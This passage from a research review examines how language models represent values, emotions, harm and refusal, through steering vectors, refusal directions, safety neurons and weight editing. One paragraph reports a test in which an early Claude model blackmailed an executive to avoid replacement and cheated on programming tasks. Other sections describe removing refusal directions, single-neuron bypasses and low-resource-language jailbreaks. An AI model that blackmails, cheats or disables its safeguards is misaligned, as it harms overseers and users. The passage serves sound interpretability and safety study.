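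Some methods find a steering vector by adjusting it until the model produces the desired output. These vectors changed the model's behaviour about as well as directions taken from its activity on ordinary text, but their correlations with the circle were close to zero. A vector can therefore push a model towards tradition without lying near conformity, which suggests that it works by a shortcut rather than through the model's own representation of tradition. Only the directions taken from ordinary text are informative about the hub theory. They reflect similarity in meaning, which is expected of a hub but not of bare pointers, though they are far from fully matching the human pattern.

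### Does a direction carry the value it is named after?

Researchers usually test a steering vector by comparing the answers it produces with unsteered answers and with answers steered by random vectors. These checks show that the vector has an effect, but a vector named after one moral theory might simply make answers more philosophical. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built vectors in the same way for two rival theories and compared them. The theories were Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces.

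To build a vector, they prompted a model either to apply one of the theories or just to give a decision with reasons, and took the difference in its activity between the two prompts. They then steered three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on dilemmas not used to build the vectors. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how far it applied each theory.

Telling the models which theory to use moved the two scores apart by between three quarters of a point and a full point, but the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced scores within a few hundredths of a point of each other. At the higher of the two main strengths, between a twentieth and a third of the paired answers were identical word for word.

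The reason becomes clear when each vector is written as a shared part s and a specific part d:

Kantian vector = s + d

utilitarian vector = s − d

The specific part accounted for only 5 to 8 per cent of each vector's squared length. The shared part pointed in much the same direction as the vector for a general request to apply some ethical theory. The same method produced distinct vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, so it can separate some opposites. A direction for how positive a text is may be easier to find than one that distinguishes between moral principles.

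Han and colleagues' vectors are less prone to this problem because they compare answers given under the same condition, but their prompted vectors show some signs of it. The evidence comes from the cosine similarity between their vectors and persona vectors for altruism and forgiveness, a method Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the automated procedure for making persona vectors, which starts from a written description of a character trait, produces answers with and without the trait, and takes the difference between the model's average activity in the two cases. Developers can subtract this vector to suppress an unwanted trait, or monitor how strongly the trait appears in a model's activity.

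| Value vector | Altruism | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence, unprompted | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Power, unprompted | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Benevolence, prompted | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Power, prompted | 0.23 | 0.09 |

As expected, benevolence is closer to both traits than power is. But the prompted vector for power also has a similarity of 0.23 with altruism, which the meaning of power doesn't explain. A more likely reason is that both vectors come from models prompted to play a role.

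### Emotions, preferences and blackmail

The best evidence on valence in a large model comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, without using the emotion's name or a direct synonym. The vector for "desperate", for example, is the model's average activity on the desperate stories minus its average over all emotions, with patterns that also vary in neutral text removed.

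The vectors respond to meaning as well as wording. When a user mentioned taking Tylenol for pain, activity along the "terrified" vector was higher for a dangerous dose than for a safe one, though only a number in the text had changed. The main axis along which the 171 vectors vary is close to valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. It accounts for 26 per cent of the variation and has a correlation of 0.81 with human valence ratings for 45 of the emotions.

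The emotions are arranged in much the same way from the early-middle layers to the late ones. Valence in this model is therefore easy to separate as a direction, but it is not confined to a part of the network that researchers could ablate like a spoke. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage, including the user's or a fictional character's, rather than a lasting mood of the model. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything.

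Valence influences the model's stated preferences. The researchers had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They then rated the activities with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Adding the vector for "blissful" while the model processed text about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

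In another test, an AI assistant at a fictional company learns that it is about to be replaced, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The test used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the released version too often recognized the scenario as a test. The early version blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of trials. Steering it towards "desperate", with a vector one twentieth the typical length of the residual stream, raised the rate to 72 per cent. Steering equally hard towards "calm" reduced it to zero. On programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly, it cheated about 5 per cent of the time when desperation was suppressed and about 70 per cent when it was strengthened.

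The vectors for "happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail. If valence alone were responsible, "sad" should have increased it. Positive emotions also had a drawback, since "happy", "loving" and "calm" made the model more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Valence and value dispositions are therefore connected, but changing one does not change the other in a predictable direction.

### Concept, valence or disposition?

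After steering, a model may score higher for benevolence because its concept of benevolence is more strongly active, which leads it to choose answers that mention kindness. It may also score higher because it represents kind acts as better than before, or because it has become more likely to act kindly. The questionnaire cannot distinguish between these explanations. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), vectors built from a different theory of morality also shifted answers to Schwartz's questionnaire in the expected directions. This makes it less likely that such effects depend on one questionnaire's wording, but the evidence still comes from questionnaires.

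Results from unsteered models give a reason to doubt that questionnaires reveal dispositions. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into multiple-choice dilemmas in which each option reflects a different value. The average correlation between ten models' choices and their own answers to Schwartz's questionnaire was only 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 people. The ten models made almost identical choices, so testing all ten provides little more evidence than testing one.

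When asked to pick the option that best fitted a named value, four of the models chose correctly 88.7 per cent of the time. Their accuracy fell slightly when they were told to answer as a person who holds the value, with the largest drop, 6.6 points, in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Huang and colleagues see this as a gap between knowing and doing. But in the dilemmas the models advise a stranger rather than act, so even the dilemmas are indirect evidence about dispositions.

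Han and colleagues built their own set of 2,973 dilemmas. The steered models usually expressed the target value more strongly than the unsteered ones, but an answer can sound more benevolent while giving nearly the same advice. In one dilemma, a team leader must decide whether to ask a struggling colleague to work overtime. The model suggested flexible hours and less work for the colleague even without steering. When steered towards benevolence, it recommended much the same and added counselling.

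The same researchers also used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based adventure games in which a player can gain power by harming others. It tests disposition better because the model has to choose actions. Steering Qwen2.5-7B towards power with the prompted vector increased power-seeking by 11.3 per cent and ethical violations by 12.3 per cent, relative to the unsteered model. Steering towards benevolence reduced them by 3.1 and 7.5 per cent. The effects are moderate, but the two values pushed behaviour in opposite directions, unlike Xu and Sun's moral theories. The vectors therefore affect the model's actions as well as its vocabulary, at least in a game.

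Tests that rely on another model as judge add further uncertainty. Han and colleagues built their vectors from answers sorted by GPT-4o-mini, which also judged the dilemmas. If it tends to mistake talk about tradition for commitment to tradition, the vectors will reproduce that mistake and the test will count it as success. Its sorting agreed with human annotators 91.5 per cent of the time, with rates ranging from 85 per cent for self-direction to 98 per cent for universalism. Deciding which of two answers expresses a value more strongly was harder, and GPT-4o-mini and three other models had an agreement score of about 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All four found the same overall trends, so the average effect is more secure than the result for any one value. Xu and Sun's finding depends less on a judge, since no judge could find a difference between identical answers.

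Prediction 4 says that concept, valence and disposition can change independently. It has reasonable support for valence and disposition, because the "happy" and "sad" vectors had the same effect on blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues' comparison of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after its training as an assistant hints that the prediction also holds for concept and disposition. The patterns of activity along the emotion vectors stayed broadly similar, and so did most preferences, but the trained model was consistently less willing to take on harmful tasks. None of these studies steered a model towards a value and then checked whether it could still define that value as well as before, so a change in how the model acts could come from a change in what it takes the value to mean.

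## Where refusal and the recognition of harm are represented

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. Refusal is a narrow value disposition, but researchers have studied it more than any other safety-relevant behaviour, partly because it is easy to measure. If any disposition in a language model is localized, researchers are most likely to have shown it for refusal.

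### One direction or several?

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they compared average activity on harmful and harmless instructions and found a direction that controlled refusal. Removing this direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones. One model would not list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous".

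The same kind of direction could both induce and prevent refusal in every model, which is unusually clear evidence. But this shows only that the direction can control refusal, and other directions might do so too.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found many others. Instead of comparing averages, they started from random directions and adjusted them until they had the desired effects on refusal. This gave them sets of directions at right angles to one another, in which every mixture also controlled refusal. With three directions, a mixture is

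r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + λ₃b₃, where no λ is negative

Such a set is called a cone. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, and larger models in the Qwen2.5 family supported more dimensions than smaller ones. This may be because larger models have a larger residual stream, with 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest.

Directions at right angles can still affect each other. When the researchers removed one, activity along another also fell in later layers. They therefore looked for directions where removing any one leaves activity along the others almost unchanged at every layer. They found several, and in one model, removing more of them together had a larger effect. This suggests that refusal depends on more than one mechanism.

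A search of this kind can also find shortcuts that a model doesn't normally use, as seems to have happened with Abootorabi and colleagues' optimized vectors for values. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that specially constructed text could change activity along one of their independent directions, but they didn't show that ordinary requests do.

Their comparison also shows that Arditi and colleagues' method captures more than refusal. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, removing the direction found by that method lowered the average score of seven models from 58.2 to 52.6. Removing the directions found by the search also lowered the score, but only to 55.1, so part of the larger drop came from how Arditi and colleagues' method calculates its direction.

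### Different reasons for refusing

Models also decline harmless requests, on the grounds that a question is incomplete, that they cannot do what the user asks, or that they have no body or feelings. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the model for which they report the comparison, two directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled those for incomplete or impossible requests.

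Yet steering along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often a model refused, though the wording differed. One direction produced professional disclaimers, another produced short expressions of confusion, and a third made the model stress that it was not human.

At the steering strengths used in the main comparison, most directions made the models refuse nearly everything, harmful or not, so differences between directions were hard to see. Weaker steering showed a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The clearest exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which made one model refuse only about half of all prompts.

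Features found with sparse autoencoders may explain why the effects are so similar. A small core of features was active in many kinds of refusal, while a larger number were active in only one or a few. This resembles the graded specialization of Prediction 5, although it concerns a behaviour rather than a concept. The features' labels are less certain, because another language model wrote them and described some features as being about harm in one set of prompts and about the model's abilities in another.

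Removing the direction for safety refusals left in place about 30 to 50 per cent of the refusals of incomplete and impossible requests. Joad and colleagues also cite work on features that stay inactive until researchers suppress earlier ones. A model may therefore have backups for refusal, much as one temporal lobe can partly compensate for the loss of the other.

### Recognizing harm and refusing

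A direction that separates harmful from harmless requests could represent harm, refusal or both, because models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two by examining harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones it had refused.

Researchers read the model's activity at the last token of the user's instruction and again at the last token of the whole prompt, after the standard chat formatting. Harmful requests that the model accepted looked like other harmful requests at the first point and like other accepted requests at the second. Harmless requests that the model refused looked like other harmless requests at the first point and like other refused requests at the second. The activity seems to reflect whether a request is harmful and then, shortly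 afterwards, whether the model will refuse it.

Zhao and colleagues then calculated a direction for harm at the first point and one for refusal at the second. The cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1 in Llama 2, yet steering along either one made models refuse harmless requests. To distinguish the two directions' effects, the researchers used a task in which recognizing harm and refusing would lead to different answers. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake, asked whether this could cause harm, and instructed it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

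| Request | No steering | Towards harm | Towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | not shown | No |

The harm direction changed the model's answer about the cake, which is good evidence that it affects how the model represents the request. The refusal direction is harder to interpret because it produced "No" even for the bomb, where "No" means that the request is harmless. It may just make negative words more likely. If so, the model's judgement about the cake could have changed even though its answer did not.

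In response to the researchers' LessWrong post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader raised the related objection that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by making words of refusal more likely. It is therefore unclear whether this direction, the best known in safety research, represents a decision to decline or only the usual way of expressing one.

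Evidence from retraining does not depend on the cake question. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning models (training them further) to accept harmful instructions hardly changed the models' internal classification of those instructions as harmful. Prediction 4 describes this kind of separation, in which the disposition to refuse changes but the recognition of harm remains. The models resemble the patients with frontal damage who broke social norms but could still recognize the lapse.

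However, recognizing that a request is harmful is more like judging its valence and knowing its consequences than like having the concept of harm. None of these experiments tested whether the models could still explain what harm is.

The separation is also partial, as predicted, because strengthening the representation of harm leads to refusal. This link can be weaker than developers would like. *HARC* (2026) also reports separable directions for harm and refusal, and describes a training method that links them more closely to make models safer.

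### When does each one develop?

If models learn what harm is from ordinary text and learn to refuse later, a direction for harm should exist before safety training. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* tested this in an open model whose developers released copies from many points in training. Directions from late in the first stage, when the model was only learning to predict text, already had a modest effect on the finished assistant. Directions from any point in the later stages worked much better.

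This supports the idea that later training builds on an existing representation of harm. But the first stage can also teach some of the disposition to refuse, because internet text includes examples of people refusing things. Joad and colleagues cite work in which models refused a substantial share of harmful requests before any safety training.

According to the LessWrong post, directions for harm vary more between categories of risk than directions for refusal do. Models may therefore represent harm in finer categories than they represent refusal. A monitor built from examples of fraud might miss some other kinds of harm, even if the model would refuse all of them in a similar way.

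The harm direction itself may not reliably measure harm. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) calculated such a direction in models from 75 training runs, at the same point in the prompt that Zhao and colleagues had used. In 71 of them, readings along the direction depended largely on which token ended the instruction. An instruction ending in a full stop could therefore give a different reading from one ending in a question mark, even if the two were equally harmful.

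After the study corrected for these endings, models trained in the same way still gave similar readings for the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.74, so some consistent information remained. Zhao and colleagues' steering results are also hard to explain by punctuation alone, but a harm probe's accuracy could depend on how the test prompts end.

### Refusal across languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model has the same refusal direction across languages, using harmful and harmless prompts in English and 13 translations. The English direction affected refusal in every language, including those written in other scripts. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well. The directions for different languages were nearly parallel at the layer where the researchers extracted them.

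Safety training itself had carried over much less evenly. The researchers gave each model 572 harmful requests in each language. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, answered 1.9 per cent of them in English and 3.5 per cent in German, but 29.2 per cent in Korean and 82.9 per cent in Yoruba. Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, was safer overall but answered 56.6 per cent in Yoruba.

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to a step before refusal, when the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The two kinds of request formed clearly separate groups in the model's activity in English but overlapped more in other languages. A model might therefore have a working refusal mechanism that many harmful requests in those languages fail to activate.

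Their measure of separation only partly supports this. It compares how close each request is to its own group and to the other group, and gives higher scores for clearer separation. In Llama 3.1, English scored highest at 0.50, but Yoruba scored 0.32 and German only 0.22, although the model was far safer in German than in Yoruba. The researchers suggest that harmful requests in Yoruba formed a compact group, which raised the score without making the boundary clearer.

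Yoruba was also the only language in the set with very few digital resources. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested three more languages, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, on a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. In English, the model answered 4.9 per cent of the harmful requests and had a separation score of 0.36.

| Language | Harmful requests answered | After strengthening the English refusal direction | Separation score |
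|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.17 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.05 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.07 |

Here the separation scores fit Wang and colleagues' explanation better. The English direction more than halved the number of harmful answers in Bashkir and Tajik, although the effect was only partial, as Ivanova notes. A refusal mechanism learned mostly from other languages was available in both languages, even though requests in them seldom activated it.

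Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Ivanova calculated refusal directions from Bashkir and Tajik text, and measured what happened when she removed each one:

effect = (share answered after − share answered before) / (1 − share answered before)

A score of 1 means that the model no longer refused anything, and 0 means no change. The Bashkir direction scored −1.30 in Bashkir because the model refused more often without it, so it can hardly have been a refusal direction. The Tajik direction scored 0 in Tajik.

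Ivanova concludes that directions from these two languages do not reliably affect refusal in any language. The failure seems less complete in her figures, because the same formula gives the Tajik direction an effect of about 0.30 in English and 0.63 in Belarusian. That direction's score of zero in Tajik is also hard to interpret, since the model had refused only 8 per cent of requests to begin with.

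Her result may also depend on her choice of layer 30, where the Bashkir and English directions were almost at right angles. The Bashkir signal was most similar to the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal at around layers 20 to 25. A shared representation could therefore exist at a different depth for each language, and a comparison at one layer would miss it.

Prediction 2, that an intervention found in one form of input will work in another, is well supported here for languages in which the model already refuses reliably. A distributed-only account, in which each language needs its own intervention, does not fit the results for German, Chinese or Thai. For languages with little training text, interventions transfer from English but do not consistently transfer back to it. We might expect this if a shared stage exists but some inputs reach it weakly, just as someone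 with an intact hub would struggle to understand sounds if the connections from hearing to the hub were damaged.

A simpler possibility is that the model understands Tajik and Bashkir poorly in general. Neither study compared refusal with comprehension in the same languages. Some prompts may also have lost their meaning, because Ivanova used machine translations and checked them through her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

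Both studies used only text. Nikankin and colleagues found that models process pictures and text differently, so a refusal direction derived from text may be less effective when the harmful part of a request is in an image.

### Small sets of safety neurons

Directions describe a model's activity, but protecting or correcting refusal in the weights also requires knowing which components produce it. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons whose activity as the model wrote was linked to safe behaviour. Intervening on about 5 per cent of all neurons could restore 90 per cent of safety performance, and the same neurons were effective on several sets of harmful prompts.

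In a model with 350,000 neurons, five per cent would still be 17,500. The key neurons for safety and for helpfulness also overlapped considerably, but the two behaviours required different patterns of activity in those shared neurons. Chen and colleagues use this to explain why training a model to be safer can make it less helpful.

*A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment in Large Language Models* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) goes further, reporting that individual neurons can control refusal in seven models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, and that different neurons represent harmful content. This extends the separation between harm and refusal to much larger models than most of the other studies used. But a neuron that can control refusal may not be where refusal is stored.

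### No part of the weights for safety alone

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, asked whether any part of a model's weights serves safety and nothing else. They used five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and started with the change that training as an assistant makes to the weights:

change = weights after training − weights before

They broke this change down into directions and ranked them by size. If the largest directions were specific to safety, they should matter more for harmful behaviour than for an unrelated skill such as mathematics.

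To test this, the researchers trained the assistant further, once on mathematics problems and once on harmful answers. They then kept the part of the new change along the largest directions and compared it with the part along randomly chosen directions. The table gives the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. A language model rated harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| Part of the new change kept | Accuracy after mathematics training | Harmfulness after harmful training |
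|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 1.55 |
| Along a random quarter of directions | 0.50 | 1.66 |
| Along the largest quarter | 0.53 | 1.80 |
| All of it | 0.61 | 2.09 |

The largest directions produced about twice as much of the effect as random ones for both mathematics and harmfulness, so they seem to be directions along which any training has a strong effect. When the researchers instead trained models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers and then removed the largest directions from the resulting change, harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together.

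Some other part of the weights might still have been devoted to safety, so Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the kinds of training directly. For two sets of directions, each at right angles to one another within its set, they calculated

overlap = sum of the squared cosines between the two sets / number of directions in the smaller set

Overlap is 1 if the smaller set lies entirely within the space of the larger, and 0 if the two have nothing in common. Safety training and harmful training push behaviour in opposite directions, so if they acted on a dedicated part of the model, they should overlap most with each other, but they never did. Harmful training overlapped most with mathematics training in models trained as general assistants, as did safety training in models trained only for safety.

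Likewise, two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently share more activity with each other than with mathematics problems. No single layer of the model that the researchers examined separated safety from general learning. A different method of safety training gave the same results.

### How both results can be true

A direction can control refusal without being used only for refusal. Arditi and colleagues tested whether some direction in a finished model changes its behaviour, while Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether any region of the model is used only for safety and stays separate as training continues. Ponkshe and colleagues accept the steering results and describe them as evidence of local control within one fixed model.

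The methods also differ in what they can detect. Ponkshe and colleagues compared large sets of directions, chosen because they account for most of the change in the weights or most of the variation in activity. A refusal direction is only one of thousands, so it could strongly affect behaviour and still contribute almost nothing to such a comparison, particularly if many layers help to produce the direction. Their results are strong evidence against a large region reserved for safety, but weaker evidence against a few specialized directions or neurons. They also tested only linear structure, so they could have missed a nonlinear division between safety and other abilities.

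Chen and colleagues' results fit both sides, because the safety neurons they identified are few but also contribute to helpfulness. In terms of the hub theory, this is closer to graded specialization than to a separate area for safety. However, these neurons affect how a model responds and may not represent its concept of harm.

Shared use also has a practical drawback. Ponkshe and colleagues cite two studies that identified safety-relevant weights and froze them while training the rest of the model. Safety still declined, probably because the unfrozen weights could change the inputs to the frozen ones.

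## Editing: does knowing where a concept is tell you where to change it?

Editing changes a model's weights, so its effect lasts, whereas steering changes the model's activity only while someone applies it. If researchers knew where a model kept its concept of honesty, they could try to correct the concept there. They have tested this approach mostly on facts, such as which city a landmark is in, because a fact has one right answer, which makes an edit easy to check.

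### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, a method for finding where a model recalls a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

On the first run, the model predicts "Seattle" and the researchers save all its activity. On the second, they add random noise to the initial vectors for "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely. On the third, they add the noise again but restore the saved activity at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored activity carried the missing information:

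effect = P(Seattle, with noise and restored activity) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the MLPs contributed much more than attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject as the model finishes processing its name, and that attention later copies the answer to the end of the sentence.

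Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes the weights of one of these MLPs. It treats W₂, the table that turns the activity of the MLP's neurons into an output, as a set of stored associations. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers record k, the neurons' average activity at the last token of "Space Needle". They then search for v, an output that makes the model answer "Paris" but hardly changes how it continues "Space Needle is a". Finally, they change the table so that k produces v:

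new W₂ = W₂ + u(v − kW₂) / (k·u)

The term in the first brackets is the difference between the desired output and the current one. The vector u is k adjusted for which neurons tend to be active together in ordinary text. This adjustment limits the effect on other associations.

The same formula shows when an edit will spill over. If another name produces the neuron activity k′, its output shifts by this fraction of the intended change:

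fraction = (k′·u) / (k·u)

The fraction is usually small when the two patterns have little in common and larger when they are alike. A hub represents similar concepts with similar patterns of activity. If a model does the same, editing how it represents honesty is likely to affect sincerity more than geography.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts, one at a time. The new answer became more probable than the old one in almost every case, and in 96.4 per cent of reworded prompts. For prompts about similar subjects, the correct answer was more probable than the false one in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. With ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, the figure fell to 40.4 per cent. After ROME changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still placed another physicist,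 Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

### The traced layer is a poor guide

ROME's success seemed to confirm that tracing finds where a model stores a fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this more directly. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already knew, and edited each one at nine different layers. If p is the probability of the new answer, their main measure of success was

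score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

A score of 1 means the edit worked completely. If tracing finds the best place to edit, the score should be higher at layers where restoring activity had a larger effect for that fact.

At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well when tracing pointed to that layer. In most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

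The editing method ROME scored above 96 per cent on average at every layer except the last, so its scores varied too little for tracing to explain much. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 per cent of the variation.

They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream. Tracing shows where the activity carries a fact, which isn't necessarily where changing the weights would work best.

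Later results mostly agree. Datta, Liu and Chhabra found in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) that editing one well-chosen layer for all facts usually works nearly as well as editing the best layer for each fact. On a set of biographical facts, the fixed layer scored 0.83 in GPT-2 XL and 0.85 in a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters, while layers chosen by tracing scored 0.69 and 0.68.

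Traced locations are also unstable. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), rewording a prompt about the Eiffel Tower moved the traced layer from 16 to 12 or 20. *Moir* (2026) reports that training a Qwen3 model to follow instructions moved the peak from layer 8 to layer 14. Further training could also make a map of a model's values out of date.

Tracing does help show where to edit in some systems. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits worked better at locations with stronger tracing effects. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in the other. Researchers would therefore have to check in each model whether tracing predicts where edits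 work.

A value may also lack a single location because people can express it as a rule or through examples. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced general rules in GPT-J. Formulas and descriptions of a rule had their strongest effects in layers 2 to 4, while instances of it had theirs in layers 13 to 15. If values behave similarly, an edit to the rule "honest people admit mistakes" could miss the layers that matter when a model judges an employee's email.

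### Too little change, too much and gradual damage

An edit can leave related knowledge unchanged. Meng and colleagues note that ROME works in one direction only, so changing the Space Needle's city does not change the answer to a question about Seattle's best-known landmark. The same problem arises in unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a trained model. *FaithUn* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "superficial unlearning" for methods that leave connected knowledge in place or erase knowledge that should have stayed.

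Editing one fact can also disturb others. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) trained small models on an artificial network of linked facts. Editing one entity distorted the model's representations of others and worsened both recall and reasoning. We would expect this if models represent concepts partly through their relations to each other.

Damage builds up when researchers make many edits. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli tested this in *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), using ROME and MEMIT, a related method that spreads changes over several layers. As they added edits one after another, the models lost earlier edits and other abilities, slowly at first and then abruptly. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) found that an interpretability tool trained on an unedited model became sharply less accurate as the number of edits grew. Correcting a value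 one judgment at a time could require many edits and might make existing monitoring tools less reliable.

### Removing knowledge by finding it first

Developers would like to remove hazardous knowledge from models, such as how to make a biological weapon, without harming their knowledge of ordinary biology. In controlled experiments, researchers often remove harmless knowledge instead, so they can check exactly what the model has lost.

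*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) argues that tracing often finds the wrong step. To say which sport an athlete plays, a model first looks up the sport, then extracts it from the residual stream and puts it in the form the question requires. Tracing measures effects on the final answer, so it tends to pick out the extraction step. The researchers instead trained probes on every layer to find where information about the sport increased fastest. They then changed which sports the model gave for the athletes by fine-tuning only the MLPs in those layers.

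The experiments used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the question was changed to multiple choice, models edited at the lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. The edited models were also retrained on the true sports of half the athletes and tested on the other half. They recovered up to 63 per cent of the old facts after edits at traced locations, but only about 20 per cent after edits at the lookup layers.

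Probes showed that this happened because the early layers still carried almost all the original information after edits at traced locations. The edits had blocked access to the knowledge without removing it. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, reached a similar conclusion about other methods, most of which hardly changed the weights that encoded a concept and mainly suppressed their effect while the model was running. Directly ablating those weights removed the knowledge.

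Nobody knows for certain which weights in a trained model hold a fact. Two groups avoided this problem by putting new information into weights they had chosen, and reached apparently opposite conclusions.

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) taught two models facts about fictional authors while allowing only a random 10 per cent of the rows in the MLPs' output tables to change. They then tried to remove the facts by changing either those rows or a different random 10 per cent. With four unlearning methods, changing the rows used in training did not reliably give a better balance between forgetting the target facts and keeping the rest.

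Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, placed personal details of invented people in chosen weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They then scored how well each unlearning method targeted those weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, although it stopped the model from giving most of the addresses. A method given the location of those weights scored 0.915. It also removed the addresses well, and fewer of them came back when the researchers trained the model on other people's details.

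The two results may be compatible, because Lee and colleagues measured forgetting straight after unlearning, while Boglioni and colleagues also measured whether it lasted. Changing the weights that store knowledge may make it harder to recover, even if changing other weights is enough to hide it. But Boglioni and colleagues compared their informed method with different algorithms, not with the same algorithm applied to random weights, so part of its advantage could come from the algorithm. For phone numbers and driver's licences, the best existing method resisted recovery equally well.

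Ordinary training may also spread knowledge more widely than either experiment did. Hazardous knowledge is linked to many parts of legitimate science, and honesty to almost every kind of conversation, so both are probably harder to isolate than an email address.

### Editing moral judgments

In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) used editing methods to replace common moral judgments in GPT-2 XL with unusual ones. For example, one edit was meant to make the model complete "Confessing to a mistake demonstrates" with "self-incrimination" instead of "accountability". They made 300 such edits for each of four ethical theories, then reworded either the action or the verb to test whether the edit still worked, with 1 as a perfect score.

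| Method | Original wording | Action reworded | Verb reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| LoRA (trains small added tables of weights) | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| SERAC (sends relevant questions to a second model) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| IKE (puts examples in the prompt) | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

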